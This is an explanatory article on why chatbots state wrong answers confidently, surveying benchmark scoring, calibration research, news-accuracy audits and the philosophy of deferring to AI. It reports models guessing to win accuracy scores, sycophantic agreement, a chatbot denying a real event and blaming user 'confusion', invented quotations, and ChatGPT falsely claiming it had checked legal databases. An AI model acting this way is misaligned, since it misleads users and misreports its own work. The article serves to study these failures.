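Of the two models, the one that makes nearly three times as many errors scores higher on ordinary accuracy. If each error subtracts 3 points, it scores far lower than the other, but a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0.

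The team's remedy is to set a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by guessing, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

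Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, including on earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in each question, an approach they call an "open rubric". They want the main benchmarks to do this because developers can ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

In February 2026 the team tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models. It also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers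 instead of abstaining.)

### Why the tone doesn't reveal a guess

A model's probabilities contain some information about whether it is guessing, but users see only the wording. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.064 between how assertive models' explanations sounded and the models' internal certainty, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A reader who judged those models' certainty by their tone would have done little better than chance.

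Post-training can also damage the internal probabilities a model gives its answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several openly released models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors. Most of their wrong answers had low probabilities, correctly signalling a lack of knowledge. After post-training, models gave invented answers probabilities of 95% or more. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to 26. These are small models, but Kalai and colleagues reprint a similar result for the much larger GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

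One likely cause is human ratings, which developers use to train the reward model, the model that scores a chatbot's answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a mostly philosophical paper, argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete. The chatbot then learns to give answers that sound knowledgeable.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives this argument some experimental support. The researchers told a model to write more or less assertively and asked people to mark the errors. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, while expert annotators found fewer. If those crowdworkers had supplied training data, they would have marked down the more accurate answers for sounding unsure. However, telling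 the model to be less assertive also made it fail to answer more often, 24% of the time, up from 3.5%.

Ratings seem to favour plain statements such as "The library is open" over both "I think the library is open" and "I'm absolutely certain the library is open". The plain version gives the reader no clue that the model might be guessing. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with phrases that emphasise certainty and −1.86 for hedged statements. In the human ratings that the researchers examined, emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the answers people rejected.

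*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred answers that stated a high numerical confidence, though to varying degrees. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models.

Human ratings are only part of post-training. *BaseCal* (2026) notes that overconfidence also appears after instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning. The proposed causes include biased rewards and overlap between the fine-tuning examples and the pretraining text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another cause, "preference collapse", in which a model trained to please people puts most of its probability on one favoured answer and neglects others that may be correct. Researchers haven't settled how much each cause contributes.

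The conversation format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. That could make a chatbot's false denial harder to correct. The paper also links human ratings to sycophancy. Training on those ratings could therefore make a chatbot sound sure both when it contradicts the woman at the library and when it agrees with the man who suspects his colleague.

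### False precision

An invented answer often contains more detail than the question needs. For example, Claude's reply about PGGB included a type of fund and a stock exchange. This is false precision, an exact figure or firm verdict that the model's knowledge can't support.

Grading answers only as right or wrong encourages chatbots to state guesses as facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". If a model's information shows only that someone was born in autumn, the answer "autumn" is true but earns nothing from a grader who wants a date. A random autumn date has about a 1 in 90 chance of earning the point. Under a confidence threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess would lose nearly 3 points on average.

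*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models used to grade answers favour longer ones even when those contain errors, and often miss subtle factual mistakes. An invented detail can therefore raise an answer's mark by making it longer, and is unlikely to lower it.

People reasonably take detail as a sign of knowledge, because somebody who gives an exact date has usually looked it up or been there. A chatbot can produce an exact date just as easily without having done either, so its detail is much weaker evidence than a person's.

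Sometimes nobody in the conversation can know the answer. The man with the email wants to know what his colleague was thinking, and a chatbot could tell him there is an 85% chance that she has read his messages. No benchmark contains the right answer, so the arithmetic of guessing doesn't apply directly. Ratings may be a better explanation, because a rater can't check the 85% either and has to judge the reply by how helpful and complete it sounds. Studies of chat logs can help show how often chatbots give verdicts like this in real conversations.

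Attaching a probability to every claim wouldn't prevent false precision, because the probability can be invented too. Even ordinary hedges are unreliable. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the internal confidence behind a model's hedging phrases varied substantially between sets of questions.

### Whether new grading would be enough

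Changing how a test is scored doesn't change a model that developers have already trained. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that an error would lose them the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all four still guessed so often that their average scores were negative. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six scoring schemes on 31 models and found that strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained. Either these models' estimates of their chances of being right were wrong, or the estimates didn't affect whether they answered. Kalai's team could reply that developers built these models under the old incentives, and that new grading would change which models they build next. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it across a full cycle of development.

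New benchmarks also wouldn't change how people rate answers. If raters keep marking down hedged answers, training on those ratings will keep pushing models to answer without hedging. This seems to be the most serious gap in the proposal. Changing both the benchmarks and the ratings would probably do more than changing either alone.

Commercial pressure could work against both changes. Wei Xing, a University of Sheffield lecturer whose argument appears in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, thinks users would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions. He adds that measuring uncertainty could require much more computing. The safeguard in the four-model test supports this second point, since it needed two answers and a comparison instead of one answer. His 30% is hypothetical, however, and a chatbot can still say what it does know or offer a guess labelled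 as one.

Of the six schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, the one that best predicted users' favourite models let a model keep trying until it was correct. This is slight evidence that people care more about eventually getting the right answer than about whether the chatbot abstains at first. But that scheme involves telling the model when it is wrong, which a user relying on a chatbot often can't do.

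Kalai and colleagues concede several limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like real use. The right penalty for a wrong answer also varies, because an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out partial answers and hedges. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

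They also place much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole field shares. This conclusion is convenient for OpenAI, which decides which scores to pursue and advertise. The arithmetic is correct regardless of who published it, but a developer could penalise errors in its own training without waiting for public leaderboards to change.

### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI made some changes of this kind. The table above shows GPT-5-thinking-mini abstaining on 52% of SimpleQA questions, where o4-mini abstained on 1%. When Kalai and colleagues later told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its abstentions fell from 63% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. This suggests that it had been withholding guesses, some of them correct, and could change its behaviour when told the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour,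 ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Google still used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025.

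OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, hallucinated over 50% less than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. The claim appears in a brief summary on the news aggregator FeedBagel, *OpenAI Research Explains Why Language Models Hallucinate and How to Improve Reliability*, which gives no details of the test. Fewer errors would be an improvement, but the figure doesn't show whether the model states its remaining errors with any less certainty. Calibration still gets little attention. In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warned that standard training would keep making calibration worse until developers treated it as a main measure of quality.

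## How often chatbots' factual answers are wrong

Published figures for how often chatbots get facts wrong range from under 1% to over 80%. Part of the gap exists because the tests ask very different questions, and much of the rest because the percentages have different denominators.

Suppose a bold model and a cautious model each get the same number of factual questions, 100. The bold model answers 60 correctly and 35 wrongly, and abstains on 5. The cautious model answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40.

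| Measure | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 35/40 = 87.5% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 35/95 = 37% | 10/60 = 17% |

The bold model scores higher on accuracy but worse on every other measure. A user who checks every answer might prefer it because it gives ten more correct answers, but a user who believes every answer is much safer with the cautious model.

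Some leaderboards report a "hallucination rate" that leaves out every question a model answered correctly and gives the share of the rest that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. That name makes it the easiest of these measures to misread. Most of the bold model's answers are right, but its rate of 87.5% makes it sound nearly always wrong. A program that abstained on every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

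### Hard questions without web search

Tests of stored knowledge usually consist of short questions with one agreed answer, which the model must answer without searching. OpenAI released the best known, SimpleQA, in late 2024. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI designed the questions to be hard for leading models, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored under 50%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

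SimpleQA counted some correct answers as errors because its answer key contained mistakes, as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) points out. The verified version has 1,000 cleaned-up questions. Neither version measures a model's accuracy in long replies, which can contain dozens of claims.

Google DeepMind's FACTS tests include a similar one, FACTS Parametric. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started from questions that interest many users and kept only those that were still challenging for models. Wikipedia had to support every answer, and the answer had to be stable or tied to a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" This makes grading fairer, but it also prevents the test from detecting the kind of failure that led ChatGPT to deny the raid on Caracas.

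The most recent scores come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Like the net score that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, the test's main score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100, so the bold model above would get 25 and the cautious one 40.

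The next table gives results from three dates. Artificial Analysis published most of the underlying scores, and *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* by karozieminski lists the hallucination rates for April 2026. Some figures are approximate because they were calculated from others.

| Model | Test version and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
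| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1, April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1, April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4.7. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, although Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly. About one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. A model can therefore answer many questions correctly without guessing often. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a net score of 48. It answered at most 66% of questions correctly, so it got no more than about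 18% wrong.

The models with the lowest hallucination rates may not be much use as sources of facts. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In August 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined to answer most questions.

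Accuracy has improved quickly. The best score on the original test was 39% in November 2025 and 57% in April 2026, and Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 at 65% in August. Fable 5.1's 68% isn't directly comparable, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. The gains don't seem to come from memorising the tenth of the questions that the company has made public, since net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

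The share of wrong answers has fallen less steadily than the share of right answers has risen. GPT-5.5 gave almost as large a share of wrong answers as Grok 4 had five months earlier, despite giving far more right ones. Its extra right answers replaced abstentions, and it still guessed at the other questions, as a developer would expect from training that rewards only accuracy.

### Developers' own figures

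AI companies also publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test using real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. The company says that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings where the model reasons least.

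OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The way they were selected can also exaggerate a new model's advantage over an older one. If two equally good models each got 5% of questions wrong, but different ones, then on a test made up of the older model's mistakes, the older model would score zero and the newer one would get almost everything right. OpenAI says only that the flagged answers came from "prior models". If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, some of Astra's advantage would be due to this selection.

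The same card reports a test without this problem, in which OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the missing search. Disclosing it may matter more for reality substitution than a few points of accuracy, because a user who learns that no search took place has a reason to distrust an answer about last night's events.

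Anthropic makes similar claims for its models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview as the best of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Such comparisons can show a developer's progress, but not how often its current product is wrong.

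### Questions about the news

Journalists have tested chatbots on questions that ordinary people ask. One of the largest studies of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

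The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from what audiences had typed into search engines. The organisers picked them from a longer list, choosing those on which the most broadcasters had published something a chatbot could use. They didn't consider how difficult the questions were. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions and attributed them to the broadcaster. An accuracy issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, while minor inaccuracies counted only as "some issues". Project staff then checked the significant faults for evidence and consistency.

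The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but not all of these answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

A chatbot can source its answers poorly and still make relatively few factual errors, as Gemini did. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about double the next-highest share, because 72% had serious sourcing faults. The other three chatbots had such faults in 15% to 24% of their answers. But by the study's counts, 14% of Gemini's answers had significant factual errors other than inaccurate quotations, the lowest share of the four. ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%.

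A sourcing fault could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, a false statement about where something came from, or a lack of any sources. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio sketch as reporting and linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of its claims. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham and reworded a third.

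One error closely resembled the Maduro denial. Two NASA astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP much the same reply and listed misinformation among the likely reasons for the user's "confusion".

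The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how chatbots use their work. Hiding the chatbots' names kept the judges from favouring one product over another, but they could still have marked all of them too harshly. Asking for a particular broadcaster's sources may also have produced some false attributions that an ordinary question wouldn't have. On the other hand, the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out many of the fast-moving stories that chatbots handle worst.

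The BBC's own results can be roughly compared with those of a smaller study it ran in December 2024. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. The first round covered 362 answers and the second covered 237. The BBC also used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free ones in the second.

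These models are well over a year old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

A start-up called Forum AI published the closest successor in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was close to 52%. The study's headline figure of 90% also counts answers that failed only on bias or choice of sources. Forum AI's own AI model graded the answers, using criteria that outside experts helped to develop.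 Any gaps in that model's knowledge could have led it to mark correct answers as wrong or miss real errors.

### False stories already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false stories that other people are spreading. Its staff keep a catalogue of provably false claims and write prompts about them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

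In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining replies debunked the claim, the debunking rate also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among replies that gave an answer, the share that repeated a falsehood rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%.

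NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that once cited their training cutoff or refused sensitive questions now search for an answer, and they treat unreliable sites as credible, including some that Russian propagandists set up to mislead them. So web search, which would have prevented the Maduro denial, can also give a model a false story it didn't have before.

Error rates vary widely around this average. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 the rate was 10% for Claude and about 17% for Gemini, while Perplexity repeated false claims almost half the time. A year earlier, Perplexity had debunked every false claim it was given.

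By January 2026 the average had fallen to just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each 2026 audit uses only ten false claims, so a few unusually persuasive or obscure ones could move the result by several points. The drop from 35% is encouraging but doesn't establish a trend.

The most informative test came in July 2026, when the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports how six chatbots answered questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled that monastery, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

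The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR compared each reply with NewsGuard's fact-checks and counted a success only if the reply challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed replies that did only some of this as "muddled", a form of failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph of its reply.

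Google objected that many of these "failed" replies contained useful context and links. The complaint about the scoring is reasonable, but a reader who stops after two paragraphs won't see a warning in the sixth. Google also called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use, which is probably true.

Unlike most of these studies, NPR's compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots completely failed to challenge a story less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the story most of the time. People who switch from a chatbot to a search engine therefore don't necessarily get better information, particularly if they read only the summary.

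### Where errors are most common

In the EBU and BBC study, the error rate varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had kept changing, and Yle's journalists observed that chatbots often combine articles from different dates into one account. After Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

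Chatbots that search the web can still get recent events wrong, because little reliable material may exist yet. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who studies political persuasion, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few good ones. Chatbots also struggle with obscure facts, because little is written about them. Without search, even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience answers only about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

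A chatbot can also go along with a false premise in a question, even when it can state the relevant facts correctly. CCStartup (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time, leaving more than a fifth uncorrected. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company has since released newer models.

The questions about the library fire and the colleague's email combine these weaknesses. None of these tests includes questions like them, but it would be optimistic to assume that chatbots answer them more accurately than questions about the news.

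### The error rate in everyday use

Most of these tests exclude easy questions, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. Suppose a chatbot gets 40 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 4%. A test designer then removes 900 questions that older models could already answer, and 30 of the 40 errors are among the 100 that remain. The same chatbot now has an error rate of 30%. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed.

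FACTS Parametric began with questions that interest users, but its designers then filtered them for difficulty, so it has the same limitation. The EBU and BBC didn't filter for difficulty, but they asked only about the news, and people also ask chatbots for recipes, translations and help with spreadsheets.

OpenAI has published one estimate that comes closer to everyday use. It tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the replies. AIgazine reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. GPT-5.1, at 1.5% and 8.8%, had done slightly worse than GPT-5, at 1.1% and 7.3%. Without web browsing, the share of GPT-5.2's responses with a major error rose to 10.9%, according to CCStartup.

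The error rate per response is higher than the rate per claim because a response makes several claims. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with eight claims has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.992⁸) of containing an error. A company that wants to look accurate can quote the rate per claim, and a critic can quote the rate per response, and both would be correct.

OpenAI produced these figures itself, using prompts it chose and a grader it ran, which may have missed errors that weren't easy to look up. Still, an error in roughly one response in 17 is a more plausible estimate for ordinary use of a good model with search than the 36% or 45% from tests on news.

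Even a perfectly accurate average error rate for everyday use would be a poor guide for someone who disagrees with a chatbot. Most everyday questions are about things the user has no view on or that millions of pages agree about. Disagreements are more likely over recent, local or personal matters, where the user was present and the model has little information. A more useful figure for the woman at the library would be how often a chatbot is wrong when it contradicts an eyewitness.

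## When it is reasonable to trust a chatbot over oneself

The woman at the library shouldn't automatically dismiss the chatbot's denial, because people misremember things, and someone who never deferred to a better source would keep many false beliefs. If she knew how often chatbots are wrong when they contradict an eyewitness, she could work out how much the denial should lower her confidence. Probability theory shows how to calculate this in the simplest case, a yes-or-no question.

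### When the chatbot disagrees

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone answers. A person gets questions of this kind right 95% of the time and a chatbot gets them right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so when one is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

person right, chatbot wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

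person wrong, chatbot right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

The odds are 0.095 to 0.045, or 19 to 9, in the person's favour. The person is therefore right with a probability of 19/28, or about 68%, and should keep the answer but hold it much less firmly. Other levels of accuracy give very different results:

| Person's accuracy | Chatbot's accuracy | Chance that the person is right after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
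| 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% |

If a chatbot is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, its disagreement gives a user no reason to change their answer. But if the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the user only 60%, a user who keeps their own answer when the two disagree will be wrong about six times out of seven.

These figures have to describe the kind of question at issue, and even then a simple accuracy rate can mislead. A chatbot that cannot search and always says the library is open will be right on almost every day of the year, but it would say the same on the morning after a fire. Despite its high accuracy, its reply is no evidence about whether there was a fire, so the woman should be as confident after reading it as she was before.

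She also needs an honest estimate of her own accuracy. She certainly saw a fire, but it was dark, and perhaps she would identify the right building only 80% of the time. If the chatbot had read that morning's local news and was right 90% of the time about such events, her chance of being right would fall to about 31%. (This assumes that the library and the building next door were equally likely to burn. If they weren't, she would have to multiply the odds by the starting odds.)

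### Whether an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

The calculation treats the chatbot's answer as one piece of evidence among others. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks some sources deserve more than this. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, explains that for Zagzebski, a source is an authority for a person who judges, after careful thought, that adopting its beliefs will serve her better than working things out herself. The authority's belief then "replaces my other reasons", as Zagzebski puts it, which philosophers call preemption. The person still has her old reasons, but she no longer weighs them against what the authority believes, much as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

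The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100 and her client on 70, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. A client who always follows the adviser gets 90 questions right, while one who sticks to his own view in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

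Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both the argument and the view. The client could get the same 90 without setting his own reasons aside, by giving the adviser's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. He could do better than 90 by following the adviser except when her advice is highly doubtful. If he spotted three of her ten errors and never rejected good advice, he would get 93. To spot them, he would have to compare her advice with what he already knows.

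Zagzebski argues that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only recognise the prescription as absurd by weighing it against other evidence, which preemption rules out. She adds that members of a cult may sincerely judge that their leader is a better guide than they are, so their beliefs would be rational by Zagzebski's test. Someone who has stopped collecting evidence will also have little of her own to rely on if she loses faith in her authority.

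*Preemptive Authority*, a defence of Zagzebski's side, argues that outrageousness is not enough to reject an expert's judgment, because some outrageous expert judgments are true. The capture of Maduro illustrates the danger of doing so, since it sounded outrageous on the morning it happened, while ChatGPT's denial sounded sensible.

Lackey's argument is stronger, because a person can weigh evidence and still defer almost completely. Someone who is right 60% of the time and disagrees with a source that is right 99% of the time has about a 1.5% chance of being right. The two views lead to different conclusions when the person has information the source lacks, as an eyewitness usually does.

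### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, so being a machine doesn't disqualify a chatbot. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot is disqualified because it has a model of how people talk but no independent model of the world, and so can have no concern for the truth. But a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people are right to believe it because it is about as accurate today as it was yesterday. Magnus's stronger point is that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic, the wording and the latest update.

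Other philosophers disagree about how closely AI systems compare with human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. According to *New Publication*, an announcement from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, the paper holds that they can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require AI to be an expert.

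For a user, knowing when to defer to an AI system matters more than deciding whether to call it an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but thinks preemption, or letting an authority's judgement replace one's own reasoning, is riskier with them than with people. Users may assume that a system with a strong record has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows none of the hesitation that might alert them to a mistake.

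Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The woman can point to the last of these, since the chatbot didn't see the fire, and probably to the first as well. Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. Those that come close include medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and do one narrow job. A general chatbot answers questions on many subjects, so a user would have to apply the rule again whenever the subject changed.

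### When the chatbot agrees

The effect of agreement has to be calculated separately, because a sycophantic chatbot agrees too easily. Suppose the man with the email initially thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleague reads his messages, and the chatbot confirms 95% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones. Out of 1,000 men in his position, 100 are right, and the chatbot agrees with 95 of them. The other 900 are wrong, and it agrees with 720 of them. Only 95 of the 815 men it agrees with are right, so its agreement should raise his belief from 10% to about 12%.

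The same answer from a less agreeable chatbot would be much stronger evidence. If that chatbot confirmed only 10% of false suspicions, its "yes" should raise his belief to about 51%. A "no" from the sycophantic chatbot is also stronger evidence than its "yes". It should lower his belief from 10% to under 3%, because the chatbot rarely says no to someone who is right.

A user who doubts an answer will often ask again. In the first example, where the person was right 95% of the time and the chatbot 90%, a second independent denial would cut the person's chance of being right from 68% to 19%. But the second answer comes from the same model, usually in a conversation that already contains the first answer. If the model would repeat its first answer whether or not it was correct, the chance should stay at 68%. A user who treated the two answers as independent would wrongly conclude that she was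 probably mistaken.

Magnus describes how a judge fined two American lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Conflicting answers from the same chatbot are more informative than matching ones, since they suggest that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues based their safeguard on this. Asking a different company's chatbot may also help, though Magnus doubts that it adds much. It would have helped on the morning of the Maduro raid, because Claude and Gemini didn't repeat ChatGPT's mistake. But different chatbots are trained on much of the same text and can share errors.

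### When chatbots corrected false beliefs

People who listen to a chatbot can end up better informed. Some of the best evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which took about eight minutes on average. With some participants, the model argued against the theory, responding to the evidence they had given. With a control group, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

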